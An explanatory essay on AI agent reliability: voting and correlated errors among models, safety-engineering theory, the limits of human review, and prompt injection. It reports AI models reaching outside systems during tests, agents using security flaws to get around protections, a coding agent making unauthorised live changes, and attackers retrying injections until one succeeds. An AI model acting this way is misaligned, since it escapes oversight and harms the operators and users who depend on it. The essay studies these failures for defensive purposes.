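AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a redesign of the tests. AISI has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

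Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside computer systems during the company's own tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a contractor's environment was connected by mistake. In this case the developers had planned the right layer of protection, isolation from the internet, but nobody had checked that it worked. A single attempt to open an outside website from inside the environment would have revealed the problem.

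Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A 30-day restore window would have closed about six months before anyone knew about the fourth case.

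## Does combining several models cancel out their mistakes?

Besides adding protective layers that do a different job from the model, engineers can have several models, or several copies of one, decide the same case and then act on the majority answer. This is von Neumann's majority scheme with language models in place of vacuum tubes. It is most attractive for long tasks, where small error rates add up.

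Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *a*, its errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. It then completes *n* steps with probability aⁿ:

| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that rebooks passengers after a storm can easily need 100 steps, and if it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will usually make at least one mistake. This calculation is too pessimistic for mistakes the agent can notice and correct, such as trying to book a full flight. It is about right for mistakes that nobody notices. For those, a task ten times longer requires an error rate ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

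### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models each decide whether a refund is allowed, and each is wrong on 5% of requests. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick which three are wrong and five ways to pick which four, so if the models err independently, the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Five mediocre models voting together make a mistake on about 0.12% of requests, far less often than one model with a 1% error rate. With thirteen models, the error rate falls to about one in a million.

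Now suppose that the models share a tenth of their errors. On 0.5% of requests, perhaps those with a well-forged death certificate, all of them are wrong. On the others, each errs independently about 4.5% of the time, so its total error rate is still 5%. The majority of five is then wrong with probability

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00086 ≈ 0.006

| Voters | Errors if independent | Errors if a tenth are shared |
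|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

Extra voters remove the independent errors but leave the shared ones, so the last eight voters barely reduce the error rate. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate of thirteen voters by a factor of about 5,000. The benefit of voting therefore depends mainly on how many errors the models share, which engineers have to measure.

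### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well on a suitable task. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). 2025 models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used voting and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

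The system worked through the puzzle one move at a time. For each move, several fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Each copy replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other, then passed it on to the copies handling the next move.

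If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the system has a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. With a lead of two, that chance would be only about 35%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

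The formula assumes independent errors, but Meyerson and colleagues found that their system's errors were not quite independent. When they kept every answer, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Many of these answers were very long or badly formatted, which suggested that the model had become confused. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded long and misformatted answers and generated new ones, which removed some of the shared errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

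The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move has one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. Each copy of the model needs only the current position and the last move. The moves are also so similar that the researchers could measure the error rate in advance on a sample.

A refund decision has few of these properties. The airline could use voting to check whether each connection leaves enough time, but a short conventional program would do that more cheaply. Steps small and exact enough for this kind of voting often don't need a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can also solve the puzzle, and explain that they chose it to study how models carry out long tasks.

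*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that adding votes from one model makes the result converge on the answer that model gives most often. The method therefore also requires that answer to be right at every step.

Voting has also helped on less artificial tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers from the same model raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. It also cites later work in which the benefit shrank as the model improved. The Humanity's First Exam results suggest the benefit may now be small for the best models on simple questions, since nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes there were systematic.

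### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, which sells AI agents, make a bolder claim for ordinary office work. Their system divides a job such as checking an invoice into small steps and gives each step to five inexpensive models from different developers. If the models' vote is unclear, it adds as many as eight more. They report that this reduced the error rate per step from 5% to 3.4 per million, which matches the manufacturing standard the system is named after.

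The claim rests on independence. Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors, and report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different developers. They also derive a limit on the error rate when the voters' errors have correlation ρ:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one model)

For thirteen voters with a correlation of 0.08, this limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. They nevertheless conclude that eleven voters could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, because they rearranged the formula incorrectly. The correct version guarantees at most 3.4 errors per million with thirteen voters only if the correlation is below about 0.00005, and it cannot guarantee this with eleven voters at all.

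The limit describes the worst case, so the system might do better. But by the rule of three, demonstrating an error rate of 3.4 per million would take nearly 900,000 correctly marked steps without an error. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Software engineers argued about the same assumption decades ago. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in the 1970s, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Its supporters expected that separate teams would rarely make the same mistakes.

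Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more, for which a carefully checked reference program supplied the right answers.

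Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults that the researchers examined affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers.

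Avižienis and his former students objected that the programming process had been too casual, and that a more disciplined one would have prevented most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had data to support this. They also pointed out that a NASA study had found dependent failures among 20 programs developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended.

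Their reply also shows how much voting helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs if the failures had been independent. Voting was therefore worthwhile, but the groups failed almost 40 times as often as independence would predict.

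### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents that combined five agent programs with 23 models. They asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more tests.

Again the failures were not independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped on average. The researchers simulated majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the majority failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The majority never failed in 68% of the groups, while 56% of single programs never failed.

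Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, but one program skews the averages. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is more than half of all the failures. Discarding it would have lowered the average from 387 to 173 without any voting. Voting does help a buyer who can't tell good programs from bad, because it protects against accidentally choosing one like this.

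Most of the remaining failures came from a single geometry mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be far too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake. Any group with two of them outvoted the correct program on 419 inputs, and 31% of all groups had at least two. The 200 acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing them.

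The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several developers' models. Changing the language or the agent program didn't prevent it.

Because this was only one programming problem, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models solved each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. To judge the votes, they compared the actual gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

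| Programs voting | Average reliability | Share of the possible gain, all programs | Share of the possible gain, one model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped much more than using different languages, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The most complementary pair of models achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right on 98% of problems. An airline choosing between five average models and one excellent one should therefore test the excellent one first.

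The twelve models did not include the largest available, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. Contest problems are also unusually clear, which should make shared misunderstandings less likely than in ordinary work. Nogueira and colleagues therefore argue that models' errors are even less likely to be independent where requirements are vague.

### Why separate models make the same mistakes

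Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument mathematically in the 1980s. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen model gets a particular request wrong. Two such models, chosen separately, both get it wrong with probability θ². Averaged over all requests, this is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

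Independence would give only the first term. The second is positive whenever some requests are harder than others.

Suppose 90% of the airline's requests are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 41%. The average error rate is again 5%. Two models now fail together on 1.7% of requests, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent, and a vote among five models lowers the error rate only from 5% to 3.3%.

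Models can also make the same mistake because they follow the same specification. If the fare rules don't cover flights that the airline moved by nine hours, five models that read those rules may all refuse the same passenger. The same can happen if they all read a booking that lists the wrong fare. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail at once for the same reason. The components of an agent system usually share the prompt, the tools and the data, any of which can cause such a failure.

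The specification isn't always to blame. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and they attributed the faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake that dominates their results looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry. An ambiguity in their specification about how to compare angles caused far fewer failures.

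Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they have the same developer or underlying design, or if both are generally accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the pattern may depend on the task.

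In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3% because weaker models outvoted it.

### What redundancy is still good for

Voting still removes random errors when a question has a definite answer. The agents have to vote before any of them acts, or five agents could each pay the same refund.

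Choosing models that fail differently also helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reductions were modest. The largest was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a very hard test where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

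Leaving a question unanswered can be useful if a clerk is available to answer it. In the Colombian test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote ignores the minority's answers, but a system can instead treat disagreement as a warning. Swedish railways did this in Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled the signals and any difference between their outputs turned the lights red.

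The airline could pay a refund automatically only if all five models approve it, refuse automatically only if all five refuse, and send every other request to a clerk. The two examples above give very different results for 10,000 requests, on which a single model would make 500 mistakes. The table assumes that the clerks decide correctly:

| Rule | Mistakes if the models share a tenth of their errors | Mistakes if some requests are harder |
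|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of five | 59 | 335 |
| Act only if all five agree | 50, with 2,060 requests for clerks | 12, with 1,360 requests for clerks |

Unanimity helps a lot with hard requests because the models disagree about them. It does little about a misconception they all share, and clerks still have to review a fifth of the requests. The airline can also choose an intermediate voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a statistical model that helps set the number of votes required when wrong approvals and wrong refusals have different costs. It is fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

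The airline would have to compare the models' answers on its own past requests to know which column it is in. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of earlier research, concludes that separately written programs improve reliability, but that it is hard to determine by how much in a particular system. Rare shared errors are the hardest to measure, for the same reason that it is hard to show by testing that a model and its protective layer are independent. If the models all depend on one piece of evidence, such as a scanned death certificate, checking it with the registry that issued it would help the airline more than asking another model to look at the same scan.

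## Can safeguards and human reviewers cause failures of their own?

Every check, second model or clerk that the airline adds is another part that can fail or interact badly with the others. Safety researchers have argued since the 1980s about how serious this problem is. Their evidence comes mostly from nuclear plants, weapons and aircraft, but it is relevant to how many layers of safeguards an AI system should have and how much it should rely on human supervisors.

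### Do more safeguards make accidents more likely?

In 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems with two properties. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see at the time (*interactive complexity*), and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (*tight coupling*). A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely harms another.

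Perrow thought that safety devices often make matters worse because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, one of his examples, engineers had added metal plates as protection in case of a meltdown. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. Five components form 10 pairs, while ten form 45, and any pair might cause a problem.

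This argument counts against some protective layers more than others. The airline's one-day delay before payment loosens the coupling because it gives staff time to act. A second model that edits the first one's decisions adds interactions. Improving the model adds no new parts, but even a very good model can be involved in an interaction that nobody foresaw. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, and the equivalent for AI would be to keep agents out of some jobs.

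A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, all of which had done dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. La Porte and Paula Consolini called their 1991 article on these *high-reliability organisations* "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". The staff trained constantly, watched one another's work and could report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Senior staff gave the orders in quiet periods, but when work got busy the person closest to a problem decided what to do, whatever their rank.

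On this view, an airline can add layers safely if it also pays for the training and gives clerks the authority to stop the agent. But the people in these organisations also knew their equipment extremely well. Clerks can't get to know a model that well if its behaviour is erratic or the supplier replaces it every few months. The Berkeley research therefore also gives the airline a reason to want a predictable model. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues later objected that the systems in these studies were less tightly coupled than they seemed. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

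The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of an accidental nuclear war was only weak evidence for the optimists, because by the rule of three, 48 years without one shows only that the risk was below about 6% a year. Sagan therefore searched the archives for near misses, and found many. In the 1960s the air force kept a bomber with four hydrogen bombs circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles away. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like an attack on the base.

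Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, though he accepted that the practices the Berkeley group described do reduce risk. In a 2004 article he explained how redundancy can backfire. Backups can share a hidden weakness, as the previous section described for voting models. People also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, and managers who feel protected take bigger risks.

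### Accidents without a failure

Leveson thinks it is a mistake to focus on failing parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from the sensors in the landing legs as the legs unfolded. The software registered this as touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its written requirements, but nobody had required it to ignore that signal. Parts can also fail without causing danger, as when the refund agent crashes and makes no mistaken payments.

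The same thing could happen at the airline. After a timetable change, the database agent correctly moves a passenger to a later flight. Another program, which cancels the return ticket of anyone who misses their outbound flight, still has the old flight number. It cancels this passenger's return ticket even though they took the later flight. Both components met their specifications, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

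Leveson's method starts from the harm, here the loss of a valid ticket. Engineers then check whether each command in the system could cause that harm by being missing, coming in the wrong situation, coming too early or too late, or lasting too long or too briefly. The ticket would have been lost even if the model had been perfectly reliable. The system-side calculation, which multiplies the model's failure rate by the share of failures a protective layer misses, also leaves out such accidents because it counts only cases in which the model fails.

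Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who edited *Resilience Engineering* (2006) with Leveson, observe that written procedures never cover every situation, so complex systems keep working largely because people adjust to what the designers did not foresee. Woods calls a system *brittle* if it performs well within the range its designers planned for and collapses just outside it. To avoid this, the airline would need clerks with enough time, information and authority to depart from the usual rules during a snowstorm. Strict limits on the agent could hinder the clerks if only an engineer can lift them.

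Their argument is about people, but it could also support the case for better models. A capable agent may find a sensible answer to a situation that no rule covers, and training it to respond the same way every time could weaken that ability.

### AI agents that repair other systems

Software companies are beginning to use AI agents to deal with outages, so a model is now part of the recovery system. The engineer Boris Tane has argued that agents should respond first to every alarm and call a person only when the problem is new to the agents. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases and then to go badly wrong. Agents suit the job because a controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity also makes its unexpected behaviour hard for people to understand.

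Hochstein fears an incident in which an agent tries to repair a problem it can't solve and makes it worse. People who step in then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it is still making changes. At the airline, for example, a fault at the bank might slow card payments. The agent restarts the payment program, deleting the payments that were waiting. Passengers pay again, the extra traffic slows the program further, and the agent restarts it again. An engineer who steps in an hour later has to deal with missing payments and double charges as well as the fault at the bank.

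Calling for help works only if the agent knows when to do it. The Princeton tests give some reason to doubt that it does, since most models' confidence on the airline tasks was no better than chance at identifying their failures. Hochstein also predicts that more advanced models will be harder to reason about. His evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal protections, which no reasonable colleague would do to finish a task. He offers no measurements, and the newest models have become more consistent on simple questions.

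No publicly documented outage since August 2026 clearly matches his scenario, but an earlier case comes close. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 after its coding agent, Kiro, made unauthorised changes to live systems. Amazon blamed user error. However, Kiro is a programming tool, and the entry doesn't describe it as part of the recovery system.

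Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 involved automatic recovery, though apparently no AI agent. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made servers freeze under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and without the defect it would have caused no disruption. As capacity disappeared, the service automatically redistributed the traffic. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists automated failover among the contributing factors.

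Such a safeguard can spread a failure. For example, ten servers might each run at 75% of capacity, with a defect that freezes any server above 85%. If one server stops and the others share its work, they run at 83% and users notice nothing. If two stop, the remaining eight rise to 94% and all freeze. This example involves only conventional software, yet it is close to Perrow's description of a normal accident.

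The engineers struggled to understand what was happening. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Reuters report that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group chats because the diagnostic data was spread across several internal systems. Microsoft now plans to use more AI agents for diagnosis.

An agent that only diagnoses can't cause the kind of incident Hochstein describes. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes one at Amazon that investigated a night-time alarm in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on call. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put the rest behind approval. The engineer still depends on the agent's account of what went wrong, which may be mistaken. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds models superhuman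 at reading logs but still poor at telling causes from coincidences, according to Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*

Repairs can also cause outages. AI tools have found so many security flaws that companies are rushing to fix them before attackers use them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a US senator's office linked botched fixes to outages at several large banks and in an internal National Security Agency (NSA) communications system. Hochstein is more cautious in the later post *Incidents in the news*, finding explicit reports of such repair work only for the NSA. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every fix. He still thinks the disruption is worthwhile, comparing it to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses.

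### The person who takes over

Designers usually expect a person to step in when automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, explained why this often doesn't work. A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator to do the tasks that were too hard to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it goes wrong.

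Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no such time. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned before automation, but later ones don't have that experience.

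Watching a system is no easier for people. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge also disliked graceful degradation in computers, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but language models can fail silently.

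A better model makes the supervisor's job harder because she gets less practice at spotting mistakes. If an airline clerk reviews 200 of a model's refund decisions a day and 1% are wrong, she sees two mistakes a day and learns what they look like. If the airline cuts the error rate a hundredfold, she sees one every 50 working days. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies the argument to outages. Engineers learn how their systems fail by fixing routine problems, which agents now handle instead. In a team of five that handles 200 incidents a year, each engineer gets 40. If an agent resolves 95% of them, each engineer gets two, and those are probably the hardest.

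Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them a simulator. The airline could route a tenth of ordinary refunds to clerks for practice. She conceded that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. Training also costs money, and managers will find it hardest to justify for systems that rarely fail, which are the ones that need it most.

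### How often people catch a dangerous request

Bainbridge's paper contains little data of its own, but AI companies now have a great deal of data on human supervision. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

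Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 89%. The published totals make it possible to work out how the two compare case by case:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the human check and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so people and the classifier tended to overlook the same commands. An engineer who assumed their mistakes were independent would expect the human check to catch almost three times as many of the classifier's misses as it did.

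The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Its data from real use is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

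The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

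The earlier version also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, it raises about 48 false alarms for every genuine one. Anthropic mostly returns blocked actions to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task, and calls the user only after repeated blocks. If the airline sent every alarm to a clerk instead, she would soon learn to dismiss them.

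A weak human check can be worse than none if it makes managers overconfident. Suppose the refund agent wrongly grants 100 refunds a month, averaging $600 each, for a monthly loss of $60,000. The airline then asks a clerk to approve each refund and, feeling safer, lets the agent handle more expensive tickets, so the average wrongful refund doubles to $1,200. If the clerk catches mistakes as rarely as the testers did, 86 of the 100 wrongful refunds still get through and the monthly loss rises to more than $103,000.

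People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been matters of taste, but they show that the users were reading. The airline might benefit more from having a clerk review the agent's plan for rebooking a whole flight than from having one approve 180 separate changes.

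### Twice as much code, with less review

Software companies offer a larger test of what happens when human review thins out. Programmers submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague traditionally reads before it takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Over the following ten months they did:

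| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. Reviewers approved most of the extra ones without comment. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly.

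Reviewers elsewhere have also become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI software from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes written without AI, as in early 2024, while the rate for changes written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by 54% for changes written without AI and by 64% for changes written with AI. A manager tracking only the review rate for changes written without AI would have missed this decline.

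In QCon San Francisco's talk *Adapt or Drift* (2026), Andrew Hatch, an engineering manager at Cisco, describes how this can happen. He uses the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model, in which costs and workload gradually push an organisation towards the limit of acceptable performance. Everything appears normal until the organisation crosses that limit.

The steady revert rate may mean that the company lost little, either because human reviews had never caught many serious defects or because automated reviews caught just as many. It may also mean that there are defects no one has noticed. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and a large number of obviously broken changes would indeed have raised the revert rate. But they warn that many defects and maintenance problems never lead to a revert.

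A developer reverts a change only if it is defective, someone notices, and undoing it seems better than writing a further fix. The revert rate is therefore

share defective × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects undone

If a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 5% are defective, and staff notice 60% of the defects and undo half of those, it reverts 15 changes, or 1.5%. Suppose it later makes 3,100 changes a month, 7.5% are defective, and staff notice only 40% of the defects and still undo half of those. The revert rate is still 1.5%, but the number of unnoticed defects has risen from 20 a month to about 140.

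These figures are invented, and nothing in the study indicates that defects rose this much, but the revert rate could not have ruled it out. Slow-acting defects also had a few months at most to appear, because AI wrote most of the code only towards the end of the study.

Code review also teaches people how a system works, so a developer who approves her colleagues' changes without reading them won't know where to look during an outage. Bainbridge warned about this loss of knowledge, which the revert rate doesn't measure.

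Managers can measure review more directly by planting mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose the airline secretly adds 100 wrong refunds to the clerks' queue and blocks the payments. If the clerks catch 30 of them and 12 genuine mistakes, the queue probably contained about 40 genuine mistakes, of which about 28 got through. The estimate is too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones. Planted mistakes also give the clerks practice, though Bainbridge warned that operators who see a machine fail too often, even when the failures are staged, stop trusting it.

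## What changes when an attacker causes the failure?

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, and an average rate is a reasonable way to measure those. If one message in a million makes the refund agent pay out wrongly, an airline with 10,000 requests a month will receive such a message about once in eight years and lose $600. But a fraudster has a reason to look for such a message, and once he finds one he can resend it from other accounts or sell it. If 500 people use it before the airline notices, the airline loses $300,000, even though the agent's failure rate for honest passengers hasn't changed.

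The search may take far fewer than a million tries, because an attacker can keep rewording messages that almost work. Angell and colleagues' experiments showed how much a small change in wording can raise a model's failure rate. An attacker who can rent the same model can also practise on it without the airline seeing.

Some of the earlier calculations therefore no longer hold. A clean test record limits the failure rate only for requests like those in the test, and an attacker sends different ones. The airline also cannot simply multiply the model's failure rate by the share of failures that a protective layer misses, because the attacker looks for a message that gets past both. Such a message may well exist if the layer is a second language model that reads the same text, but not if it is a program that only compares dates in the booking database. Determinism can even help the attacker,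 because a message that has worked once will keep working.

Attackers can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4.7%, the formula gives a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. Gray Swan measured success rates of 4.7% for a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt rate would still badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

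### Text that works as an instruction

The attacks in that test were *prompt injections*, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) in which someone emails an AI assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's emails to a third party. This is an *indirect* injection, because it arrives in material the assistant is processing for somebody else. In a *direct* injection, the user types the instruction. The airline has to expect both, since a passenger might write instructions to the agent directly or put them in a scanned certificate.

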